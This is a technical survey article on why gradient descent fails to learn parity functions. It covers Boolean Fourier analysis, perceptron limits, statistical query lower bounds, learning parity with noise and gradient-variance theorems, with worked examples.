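# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent struggle to learn parity and other simple functions

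## Parity, Boolean functions and gradient training

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of ones, so 1001 is even and 1011 is odd. A parity function computes the parity of a chosen subset of the bits and ignores the rest. Parity functions have very short descriptions, a small neural network can compute any of them, and a few dozen examples are enough to work out which of thirty bits matter. Yet gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all modern neural networks, usually fails to learn them once the subset is even moderately large. Parity has been a standard hard case in learning theory since the 1990s, and it bears on the wider question of which functions training produces, out of all those a network could compute.

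### Boolean functions and their Fourier expansion

A Boolean function takes n input bits and returns one bit. Theorists usually code each bit as −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off, instead of 1 and 0. With this coding, a product of bits is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are on. The parity on a set S is the product of the input bits whose positions are in S. For example, if n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the parity is x₁x₃. The learner usually does not know S. The function is called a k-sparse parity if S has k members and k is much smaller than n, and the full parity if S contains every position.

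Majority and juntas serve as comparisons for parity. Majority returns whichever value most of its inputs have. A junta depends on only a few of its n inputs. The name comes from voting. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012), a set of lecture notes, treats Boolean functions as rules for an election between two candidates, and under a junta a few voters decide the outcome. A k-sparse parity is a junta, and so is the majority of three fixed bits out of a hundred.

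Parities are also the building blocks of every other function on bits. Any function of n bits equals exactly one weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities (the constant 1 counts as the parity on the empty set). This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the weights in it are its Fourier coefficients. For the majority of three bits the expansion is

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three bits are +1, the right-hand side is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If only x₃ is −1, the single-bit terms sum to 1/2 and the last term adds 1/2, which again gives 1.

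Each coefficient is the correlation between the function and a parity, which is the average of their product over uniformly random inputs. For functions with values ±1, this is the fraction of inputs on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they differ. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs (on the other two, x₂ and x₃ both differ from x₁), so the coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only on the two inputs where all three bits are equal, so that coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −½. It agrees with x₁x₂ on half the inputs, so the expansion has no x₁x₂ term. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of a Boolean function's coefficients always add up to 1. Majority has four nonzero coefficients, each ½ or −½, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1.

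Two different parities have no correlation at all. The proof in the textbook version, O'Donnell (2021), takes two lines:

1. The parity on S times the parity on T is the parity on the positions that lie in exactly one of the two sets, because a bit that lies in both appears squared, and its square is 1.
2. Random bits are independent and each averages 0, so the average of their product is 0, unless no bits remain in the product, which happens only if S = T.

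This makes S hard to find by trial and improvement. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the current guess is x₁x₂x₃. Every position in the guess is right and only one is missing, yet the guess gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than chance.

### Loss, gradient and batch

The simplest suitable network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written [z]₊ = max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values:

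N(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ[wⱼ·x + cⱼ]₊.

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, which measures how far the network's output N(x) is from the correct label y. One common choice is the squared loss, ½(N(x) − y)². Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, describe training as trying to minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs. The gradient of the expected loss contains one slope for each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope.

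Theorists call the gradient of the full average the population gradient. Nobody can compute it directly for large n, because there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages the gradient over a random batch of b examples at each step. This batch gradient is the population gradient plus sampling noise, which shrinks as b grows.

Fourier coefficients appear in the gradient of even a simple linear model. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and starts with all weights at zero. Under the squared loss, the population slope for wᵢ is minus the average of y·xᵢ, which is minus the target's Fourier coefficient on the single bit i. If the target is the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3, the slopes are −½ for those three weights and 0 for all the others, so the first step changes only the weights on the relevant bits. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, all n slopes are 0, so the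 gradient does not distinguish the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. A linear model could not compute this parity anyway, and a network with hidden units is not stuck so completely, but it faces the same kind of difficulty.

### Three questions, and a network that computes parity

When training fails on a function, three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the network can represent the function, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it. The second is whether the examples determine the function, rather than fitting several candidates equally well. The third is whether training can find suitable weights when they exist and the data suffice. Parity is a useful case because the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes, and one can write out both answers in full.

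Start with representation. The parity on S depends only on how many bits in S are on, so it is a function of a single number, the sum t of the inputs in S. As t runs through its |S| + 1 possible values, the correct output alternates between +1 and −1. A ReLU network can draw such a zigzag, since each hidden unit adds one bend to the line. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, who describe the result as folklore, give the weights for a network of width |S| + 1. For a parity on three bits it is

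N = [4 − t]₊ − 4[2 − t]₊ + 8[−t]₊ − 12[−2 − t]₊.

| Bits in S that are on | t | Sum of the four terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 4 + 0 − 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 − 12 + 8 − 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 | −1 |

The same construction works for larger sets. Unit j, counting from 0, computes [|S| + 1 − 2j − t]₊ and has output weight 4j(−1)ʲ, except for unit 0, whose output weight is 1. The length of the whole weight vector is at most 6|S|^(3/2), so the construction doesn't need enormous weights.

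The width needed depends on how the output is read. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) uses only n hidden units for parity on n bits, because the output passes through a sigmoid (a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and only the sign of the value entering the sigmoid matters. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) first gives a general construction with 2ᵏ hidden units for k-bit parity, then gives three-bit networks with six and four units. The networks in its experiments did not reach the four-unit solution, a hint that training need not produce the design a person would choose.

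Some architectures cannot represent some parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that if a network's output is a polynomial of degree below k in the inputs, the network cannot compute a k-bit parity, and its output has zero correlation with one. This is because such a polynomial is a weighted sum of parities on fewer than k bits, each of which has zero correlation with the target.

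### What Minsky and Papert showed in 1969

A limit of this sort made parity famous. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed what they called the simplest learning machines. Their perceptron has a set of partial predicates, which are yes-or-no features of some of the inputs, and outputs yes if the weighted sum of their values exceeds a threshold. Learning changes the weights but not the predicates. The perceptron's order is the largest number of inputs that any one predicate depends on, and Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron has order 1. Under the parity theorem, as stated in *Chapter 9* of a set of university lecture notes, a perceptron must have order n to compute the parity of n bits.

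An order-1 machine cannot compute parity even on two bits. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c. Its values at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do its values at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Parity requires both values in one pair to be above the threshold and both in the other pair to be below it, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

The proof for n bits uses symmetry. Reordering the inputs leaves the full parity unchanged, so averaging the machine over all reorderings preserves its answers. The averaged total depends only on the number m of bits that are on, and if no predicate depends on more than k inputs, that total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, the polynomial must cross the threshold between each pair of consecutive values of m from 0 to n. That makes n crossings, so its degree, and therefore k, must be at least n. The book's chapter *Linear Separation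 and Learning* also notes that the coefficients for parity may take up much more storage than a plain list of the inputs the machine should accept.

Hidden layers remove this obstacle to representing parity. A hidden ReLU unit can depend on all n inputs, and n + 1 such units can compute the full parity. Training now also adjusts the features, which Minsky and Papert's perceptrons held fixed. But their theorem and this construction both concern whether suitable weights exist. Neither establishes that a training procedure will find them, and in 1969 nobody had an efficient procedure for training several layers.

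### Recovering S from a handful of examples

The examples contain enough information to find S. This is easier to show with bits coded as 0 or 1, where 1 means on. Let aᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The label is then a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so each example is one linear equation in the unknown a's. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds them, and Shoshani and Shamir note that the number of examples it needs is only proportional to n. For example, take n = 4 and a hidden set S = {1, 3}.

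| Example | Bits | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 | a₁ + a₂ = 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 | a₂ + a₃ = 1 |
| C | 1011 | 0 | a₁ + a₃ + a₄ = 0 |
| D | 0101 | 0 | a₂ + a₄ = 0 |

Adding A to C cancels a₁ and leaves a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1. Adding B to that cancels a₂ and a₃ and leaves a₄ = 0. D then gives a₂ = 0. With a₂ known, A gives a₁ = 1 and B gives a₃ = 1, so S = {1, 3}. Each of the four examples halved the number of candidate sets, from sixteen to one.

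Random examples sometimes repeat information, so a few extra are prudent. A wrong candidate agrees with the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits n + c random examples with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below 2⁻ᶜ. For thirty bits, forty examples leave less than one chance in a thousand of ambiguity. The lack of correlation between parities hinders a learner that improves its guess gradually, but it helps here because each random example rules out any given wrong candidate with probability one half.

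The method depends on correct labels. After A, B and C, two candidates remain, {1, 3} and {2}, and D decides between them. If D were mislabeled, elimination would return {2} with no sign of the error. Computer scientists conjecture that learning parity from noisy labels is hard, and some cryptography relies on that conjecture.

So suitable weights exist, and there is enough data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew S at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times more than it needs to represent the function. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than random guessing in any reasonable training time. This is consistent with a 1990s theorem about learners that use only averages over examples.

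### Inductive bias, and three ways to be simple

Elimination needed only four examples because it assumed that the target was a parity. Without that assumption, examples A, B, C and D leave 4,096 of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits possible, and exactly one of those is a parity. Every learning procedure needs some way of choosing among the functions that fit its data, whether a designer built it in or it is a by-product of how the procedure works. This tendency to choose some functions over others is the procedure's inductive bias. Elimination has an extreme and explicit bias. A network trained by gradient descent also has one, but nobody specified it explicitly.

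A natural guess is that gradient training favours simple functions, but "simple" has at least three standard definitions. Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Degree is the size of the largest set of input bits with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. Sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to an input that flip the output, averaged over all inputs.

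| Function of n bits | Description length | Degree | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input bit | very short | 1 | 1 |
| AND of all bits | very short | n | n/2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Majority (n odd) | very short | n | about √(2n/π) |
| k-sparse parity | short: a list of k positions | k | k |
| Full parity | very short | n | n |
| Typical random function | about 2ⁿ bits | almost always n | about n/2 |

The full parity is among the simplest functions by description length but the most complex by sensitivity, because flipping any bit flips the output. Its sensitivity is about twice that of a random function. Degree alone distinguishes parity less well, since AND and majority also have degree n. They differ from parity in where their Fourier weight lies. O'Donnell shows that sensitivity is the average degree of a function's Fourier terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. Majority has about 64% of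 that squared weight on single bits however large n becomes, whereas a parity has all of it on S.

Even a function's degree depends on the arithmetic used. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, every parity is a polynomial of degree 1, which is why elimination solves it quickly. Networks compute with ordinary numbers, over which its degree is |S|. Simplicity bias, the finding that trained networks favour simple functions, therefore leads to opposite predictions about parity depending on how simplicity is measured.

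## Learning from averages, and the proof that parity defeats it (1993 to 2003)

A single wrong label can make Gaussian elimination fail, and many learning algorithms of the 1980s had the same weakness. One method for learning an AND of a few unknown bits removed a bit from its list of candidates if it was 0 in any positive example, so one mislabelled example could permanently remove a correct bit.

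Theorists mostly studied such algorithms in a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random examples with correct labels and must, with high probability, produce a function that agrees with the target on nearly all inputs. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird added label noise to this model, making each label wrong with some probability η below one half, independently of everything else. By the early 1990s researchers had noise-tolerant algorithms for a few problems, but no general way to make an existing algorithm tolerate noise. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998), the full version of a 1993 conference paper, provided a general method.

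### Statistical queries

Under this recipe, the learner sends questions to an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind, instead of seeing individual examples. A statistical query (SQ) consists of a function q(x, y) of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle returns a number within τ of the average of q(x, y) over the whole distribution of inputs, where y is the correct label. The learner must succeed whichever number in that range the oracle returns. Kearns allowed only yes-or-no questions; the wider version here is the one in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016).

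Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, coded as ±1. Here are two possible queries:

- q(x, y) = x₁y. Its average is the target's Fourier coefficient on bit 1, so the true answer is ½ for the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the parity x₁x₃.
- q(x, y) = 1 if x₁ = x₂ and y = +1, and 0 otherwise. For the parity x₁x₂ the label is +1 whenever the two bits are equal, so the true answer is ½. For x₁x₃ it is ¼.

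The query x₁y is a correlational query (CSQ), because it asks only for the average of the label times a function of the input.

A learner is efficient if its number of queries, the time needed to evaluate each q, and 1/τ are all at most polynomial in n. The bound on 1/τ ensures that the oracle can be simulated with a polynomial number of random examples, since averaging q over about 1/τ² examples gives an answer accurate to within τ. A tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million examples.

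Noisy labels do little harm to an average. A wrong label reverses the sign of x₁y, so noise at rate η multiplies the average by 1 − 2η. If η = ¼ and the target is the majority of three bits, the noisy average is ¼ instead of ½, and the learner can correct it by doubling. Doubling also doubles the sampling error, so in general the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. For queries q that are not correlational, Kearns corrects only the average over the inputs on which the label affects q. If the learner does not know η, it can try a range of guesses and keep the resulting function that fits the data best.

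Any algorithm that works with statistical queries therefore also works with noisy labels. Kearns found that practically every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned this way, with parity the notable exception. Reyzin's (2020) survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, lists many methods that now have SQ versions, including gradient descent, support vector machines, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, and only a few that don't, among them Gaussian elimination and hashing. Gradient descent has an SQ version because the population gradient is an average over examples. Under the squared loss, the slope for a weight is the average of (N(x) − y) times the rate at which N(x) changes with that weight, so the label appears only in a correlational term, the average of y times that rate.

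### Why averages reveal so little about S

The proof that no efficient SQ learner exists for parity needs only the Fourier facts from the previous section. Let the inputs be uniformly random, the target be the parity on an unknown set S, and q be any query with tolerance τ.

1. Since y is either +1 or −1, one can write q(x, y) = g(x) + h(x)y, where g(x) is half the sum of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and h(x) is half their difference. The function g ignores the label. In the second example query, g and h are both ¼(1 + x₁x₂).
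2. The true answer is the average of g plus the average of h times the parity on S. The latter is by definition the Fourier coefficient of h on S, so the answer depends on S only through this one number.
3. The values of h lie between −1 and 1. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of its coefficients add up to the average of h², which is at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² sets can therefore have a coefficient larger than τ in size.
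4. For every other set, the average of g is within τ of the true answer, so the oracle may return it. That number is the same for all these sets and tells the learner nothing about which of them is S.

Each query therefore eliminates fewer than 1/τ² candidates. There are 2ⁿ candidates at the start, so a learner must make at least (2ⁿ − 1)τ² queries to narrow them down to one.

In the second example query, h has only two nonzero coefficients, ¼ on the set {1, 2} and ¼ on the empty set. The true answer is ½ for these two sets and exactly ¼ for all the others, so even a perfectly accurate reply could not distinguish {1, 3} from {5, 8, 9}.

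For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidate sets. At a tolerance of one in a million, each query eliminates at most 10¹² of them, so the learner needs about 10¹⁸ queries. At a billion queries per second this would take forty years. If the learner could see the examples directly, with correct labels, Gaussian elimination would almost certainly find S from 110 examples.

Asking only for a function that beats guessing doesn't make the problem much easier. A function with 51% accuracy has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and by Parseval's theorem again, no function has a correlation that large with more than 2,500 parities. As long as many more candidates than that remain, any function the learner chooses will have close to chance accuracy on almost all of them. If S is equally likely to be any of the sets, a learner that makes a million queries at the tolerance above has less than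 one chance in 10¹² of happening to make one whose answer depends noticeably on S.

Kearns originally proved the result differently. He fixed a yes-or-no query, drew S at random, and calculated how much the true answer varies with S. The variance is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, which for n = 100 means a standard deviation below 10⁻¹⁵. The answers for different sets therefore differ by far too little to detect at any reasonable tolerance.

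The theorem depends on the tolerance. If the oracle gave exact answers, a single query could identify S, because the learner could choose an h whose coefficients are all different and look up the one that matches the answer. For n = 100, the bound gives no useful limit on the number of queries once τ falls to about 2⁻⁵⁰. But estimating an average that accurately from random examples takes about 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so the learner would need too many examples instead of too many queries.

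### Statistical query dimension and parities on k bits

The argument relies only on there being many parities that are uncorrelated with each other. Blum, Furst and colleagues generalized this in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994) by defining the SQ dimension. For a given distribution of inputs, the SQ dimension of a class of functions is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in size. If every query has a tolerance of at least 1/d^(1/3), and d is at least 16, a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do even slightly better than guessing.

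The original proof was long because functions that are only nearly uncorrelated do not satisfy Parseval's theorem exactly. Szörényi's *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* gives a much shorter proof for correlational queries, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In Reyzin's version, a reply of zero eliminates at most 2d/(dτ² − 1) of the d functions. For the full class of parities, this is about 2/τ² functions per query, twice the figure derived above.

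Blum, Furst and colleagues also proved a converse, that d queries of tolerance 1/(3d³) are always enough to beat guessing. The learner queries the target's correlation with each of the d functions in a largest possible collection. At least one correlation must exceed 1/d³ in size, because otherwise the target could join the collection. So the SQ dimension determines, up to polynomial factors, whether averages help in learning a given class.

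For k-sparse parity, the candidates are the sets of exactly k positions. Lin's lecture notes, *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model* (2022), give the SQ dimension as the number of such sets, "n choose k". The table shows the results of the previous section's argument for n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples per query.

| Bits in S (k) | Candidate sets | Least number of queries |
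|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 1 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 17 |
| 5 | 75 million | 7,529 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.7 billion |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |

A learner can always find S by brute force, making one correlational query for each candidate set. The true answer is 1 for S and 0 for every other set, so even a tolerance of 0.4 is enough to tell S apart. When k is fixed, say at 3, this takes about nᵏ queries, which is polynomial in n, so sparse parity can be learned from averages, though slowly. If k grows with n, however slowly, the number of candidates grows faster than any polynomial in n.

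This was the main negative result of Blum, Furst and colleagues, whose real interest was in decision trees and DNF formulas. A decision tree tests one bit at a time and outputs a value when it reaches a leaf, and a DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. A tree with about n leaves can compute any parity on log₂ n bits, because it needs one leaf for each setting of those bits, and a DNF formula with about n terms can do the same. Both classes therefore contain a superpolynomial number of uncorrelated functions, so no efficient SQ algorithm learns either, even on uniformly random inputs. This limit applies to ID3, a popular program for building decision trees from data.

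Valiant later proposed a model of evolution in which selection acts on the average performance of slightly mutated variants. Reyzin describes a theorem by Vitaly Feldman that the functions that can evolve in this model are exactly those that correlational queries can learn. Parity therefore cannot evolve in this model either.

### Parity with noisy labels

Every SQ algorithm tolerates noise, and Kearns asked whether, conversely, every class learnable from noisy labels is learnable from statistical queries. Parity was the natural candidate for a counterexample. Finding S when each label is wrong with probability η is called learning parity with noise.

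A number of examples proportional to n is still enough to identify S, because with η = ¼ the correct parity agrees with about 75% of the labels and a wrong one with about 50%. However, the only obvious way to find S is to test all 2ⁿ sets.

Gaussian elimination fails on noisy labels because it adds examples together. With bits coded as 0 and 1, the sum of several labels is correct only if an even number of them are wrong. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. At η = ¼, this is 62.5% for two labels and 50.05% for ten. Elimination on 100 bits typically adds about fifty labels, so the result beats a coin toss by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

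If only 1% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 100 examples has no errors about 37% of the time, so a learner could run elimination on fresh batches until it found a set of input bits whose parity matched most of the labels. If 25% are wrong, the chance of an error-free batch is about 3 in 10¹³.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman get around this by using far more examples than necessary and adding only a few of them together. Their algorithm divides the n positions into blocks of equal length and groups the examples that have the same bits in the last block. Within each group, it picks one example, adds it to all the others and then discards it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero. The algorithm repeats this for each earlier block until only the first block can be nonzero. Each remaining string is then a sum of 2ʳ⁻¹ original examples, where r is the number of blocks.

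For example, suppose n = 4 and the bits are split into two blocks of two. The examples 1011 and 0011 both end in 11, and their bitwise sum modulo 2 is 1000. Without noise, the sum of their labels modulo 2 would equal the parity of 1000, which is 1 if position 1 belongs to S and 0 if it does not. With noise rate η = ¼, this sum is correct 62.5% of the time, and the majority result over many independent pairs is almost always correct. Rotating the positions gives the same test for every other bit.

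For 100 bits and η = ¼, the bits can be split into four blocks of 25. A run starts with about 134 million examples, and each round of cancelling discards at most 34 million. At the end, the string 1000…0 appears among the survivors about 63% of the time, as the sum of eight examples, and its vote is right with probability 50.2%. About a million votes are enough to decide one position with confidence. This takes roughly 10¹⁴ examples, whereas exhaustive search would have to test 10³⁰ sets. Shorter blocks need fewer examples per run but require longer sums, which make the votes less reliable. With the best block length, the running time and the number of examples are both at most 2 to the power cn/log n, for some constant c.

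This is only slightly better than 2ⁿ, but it is enough to answer Kearns's question. There are n^(log log n) parities in which S lies within the first log n · log log n positions. That is more than any polynomial, and these parities are all uncorrelated, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them. The block algorithm can learn them in time polynomial in n because it only has to consider those positions. Some problems are therefore efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

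The gap is narrow, since log log n is only a little over 4 even when n is a million, and Reyzin calls the class "admittedly artificial". The algorithm is also efficient only if the noise rate η stays fixed as n grows, because its running time rises steeply as η approaches one half. The running time of SQ algorithms grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − 2η). In *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, Jackson (2001) described it as an open question whether every noise-tolerant algorithm with this polynomial dependence has an SQ counterpart. Reyzin reports that the general problem, where S can be anywhere among the n positions, is widely believed to have no efficient algorithm.

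The lower bound does not apply to the block algorithm because the algorithm compares examples with each other, whereas a statistical query uses one example at a time. The model can be extended to allow queries about several examples at once, such as how often two random examples have the same label and agree in their first bit. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman proved that this gains little for small groups. If queries about groups of up to about log n examples can beat guessing on some class, so can ordinary queries. Queries about groups of n examples can learn parity, because a single query can measure how often elimination on n random examples would put position 1 in S.

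### Conditions of the theorem

Unlike most hardness results in computer science, the SQ lower bound does not depend on an unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP or the security of some cipher. It counts queries, not computing time, so it would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power between queries. But it applies only to learners that get all their information about the labels from the oracle. Gaussian elimination is not restricted in this way, and it learns parity efficiently from clean examples.

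The bound also requires S to be unknown. Its proof counts the sets that remain possible, so it doesn't apply to a single fixed parity. For example, a program with {1, 3} written into it learns the parity on {1, 3} without any queries. Proving that a network fails on one fixed parity, such as the full parity, requires a different argument. The input distribution matters too, because parities are uncorrelated when the bits are uniformly random but can be correlated under other distributions.

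The oracle's error is the least realistic part of the model. The proof assumes the least helpful reply within the tolerance, whereas the error in a real sample average is random. Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* explains why this difference often matters little. If each answer has Gaussian noise, an extra shift much smaller than the noise is almost impossible to detect, even over many queries, so the noise can hide the dependence on S as adversarial error does. Reyzin covers another version with random error, in which the oracle draws a fresh sample for each yes-or-no query and reports the exact average over that sample. Ke Yang proved that the total number of examples such a learner needs is at least proportional to the SQ dimension, which is 2ⁿ for the full class of parities.

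These results restrict either the precision of each answer or the kind of question. Stochastic gradient descent computes real-valued averages over small batches. Whether it counts as an SQ algorithm depends on the batch size and how precisely it uses the gradient.

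## How little a gradient says about a parity (from 2016)

A statistical query learner can ask for any average it likes, whereas gradient descent always computes the gradient at its current weights. One can therefore measure directly how much that gradient depends on S. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did so with a short theorem about any family H of possible targets that are uncorrelated with each other, such as the 2ⁿ parities. Fix the weights, pick a target from H at random, and compute the population gradient. The variance of this gradient, which is its average squared distance from its mean over all the targets, is at most

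G²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of targets. To define G, let g(x) be the vector of slopes of the network's output N(x), one for each weight. Then G² is the average squared length of g(x) over all inputs.

Under the squared loss, the proof takes four steps:

1. As the previous section noted, the target h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x)g(x).
2. Take a single weight, with slope gᵢ(x). If the targets are parities, the average of h(x)gᵢ(x) is a Fourier coefficient of gᵢ. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of these coefficients add up, over all the targets, to at most the average of gᵢ². (For any other uncorrelated functions whose squares average at most 1, Bessel's inequality gives the same limit.)
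3. Dividing by |H| gives the average over the targets, and adding up over all the weights gives at most G²/|H|.
4. This is the average squared distance of the target-dependent part from zero. Its average squared distance from its own mean cannot be larger.

The theorem also covers losses of the form r(N(x)y), where the label y is ±1 and the slope of r is at most 1 in absolute value. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − N(x)y), is one example. The gradient of such a loss splits into a part that does not depend on the label and a part proportional to it, as a statistical query does. The same steps apply to the second part.

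For n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion parities, so the gradient for a typical S lies within about G/32,768 of the mean. Fewer than one parity in 100,000 moves the gradient at least 1% of G from the mean. Sampling noise is much larger than the typical difference. Early in training, when N(x) is close to 0, the gradient from a batch of b examples differs from the population gradient by about G/√b. Reducing that error to G/32,768 would take a batch of about a billion examples, the number of possible 30-bit inputs, while Gaussian elimination needs about forty examples.

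### The experiment with random parities

This matches the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described earlier, in which a network with 10n hidden units did worse as n grew from 5 to 10 to 30, and no better than guessing at n = 30. They included each position in S with probability one half, so at n = 30 the parity depended on about fifteen bits. They trained with the hinge loss and tracked accuracy for about 50,000 steps.

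The theorem roughly explains why the change is so abrupt. The typical shift in the gradient is at most about G/6 for n = 5 and G/32 for n = 10. A batch of a thousand examples estimates the gradient accurately enough to detect either shift, but no practical batch is large enough to detect the shift at n = 30.

### Why depth, width and good minima do not help

The proof requires only that the network's output be differentiable with respect to its weights. A deeper network has different derivatives, but each one is still a function of the input, and no function can correlate noticeably with many parities.

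A wider network can have a larger G. With one hidden layer and weights of ordinary size, doubling the number of hidden units roughly doubles G², and therefore the bound, but adding one input bit halves the bound again. A larger G would help little anyway, because the sampling noise grows in proportion to G.

At almost any setting of the weights, the loss slopes in nearly the same direction for every S, even though the best weights are very different for each S. Gradient descent can therefore keep moving downhill without getting any closer to the best weights. The gradient does depend on S near weights that already compute the parity on S, but any given weights are close to a solution for only a few of the 2ⁿ parities, so this dependence makes hardly any difference to the average over all parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that neither local minima (points where every small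 step increases the loss although better weights exist elsewhere) nor saddle points (flat points that are not minima) were the main problem, although people often blame failed training on local minima.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The theorem covers a single gradient at one setting of the weights. Extending it to training requires a limit on gradient precision, the smallest difference in a gradient that the procedure can detect. Suppose each step uses a gradient with an error of at most ε, and uses the mean gradient over all targets whenever that mean is within ε of the true gradient. Training then follows the same path for every S until it reaches a point where the true gradient is more than ε from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens at any given step on that path for at most a fraction G²/(ε²2ⁿ) of the parities, so it happens within T steps for at most a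 fraction TG²/(ε²2ⁿ).

For n = 100, with an error of a millionth of G and a billion steps, the bound is less than one parity in a billion. For n = 30, with an error of a tenth of G and 50,000 steps, it is below 0.5%. But with an error of a thousandth of G, the bound for n = 30 becomes useless after about 1,100 steps. Ohad Shamir proved a formal version of this argument in 2016. In his version, the error can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

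The conclusion requires some limit on precision. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the 2017 theorem does not prove that SGD fails on parity, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct S from the gradients on a list of random examples.

### Cross-predictability

The variance theorem requires a family whose members are exactly uncorrelated. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, replaced this condition with an average. Draw two targets F and F′ independently from the distribution of possible targets, take the correlation between them, and square it. The average of this square is the cross-predictability of the distribution:

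Pred = E_{F,F′} [ (E_x F(x)F′(x))² ].

For a random parity on k of n bits, two draws have correlation 1 if they pick the same set and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1/(n choose k). With n = 100, it is 1/161,700 for k = 3 and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for k = 10. The proof above still works, but with a weaker bound of G²√Pred on the variance of the gradient.

Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent fails whenever the cross-predictability falls faster than any inverse polynomial in n. For random k-bit parities, this happens whenever k grows with n. The noise can be exponentially small, far too weak to interfere with Gaussian elimination if it were added to the labels instead. They proved the same for SGD with limited memory per example. If k stays fixed, gradient descent can succeed, for instance with a network whose first layer already contains every product of k bits.

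High cross-predictability does not guarantee that learning succeeds. Suppose the target is the constant +1 with probability 1/ln n, the constant −1 with the same probability, and otherwise a random function. Two draws of the target are both constant with probability 4/(ln n)², which is large compared with any inverse polynomial in n. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the random functions.

Abbe and Sandon expect low cross-predictability to be unusual in tasks such as image recognition. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which in turn correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have some correlation with the colour of that pixel, so training can start from that correlation. A parity on many bits has no simpler features like these that correlate with it.

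### Waves, modular multiplication and small networks

Parity is a periodic function of the number of bits in S that are on, since its value repeats whenever that number increases by two. Shamir's 2016 theorem extends the variance bound to periodic functions in general. It applies to targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a known periodic function, v is an unknown vector with norm r, and the input x has a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian. Under the squared loss, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as r and the dimension of x grow.

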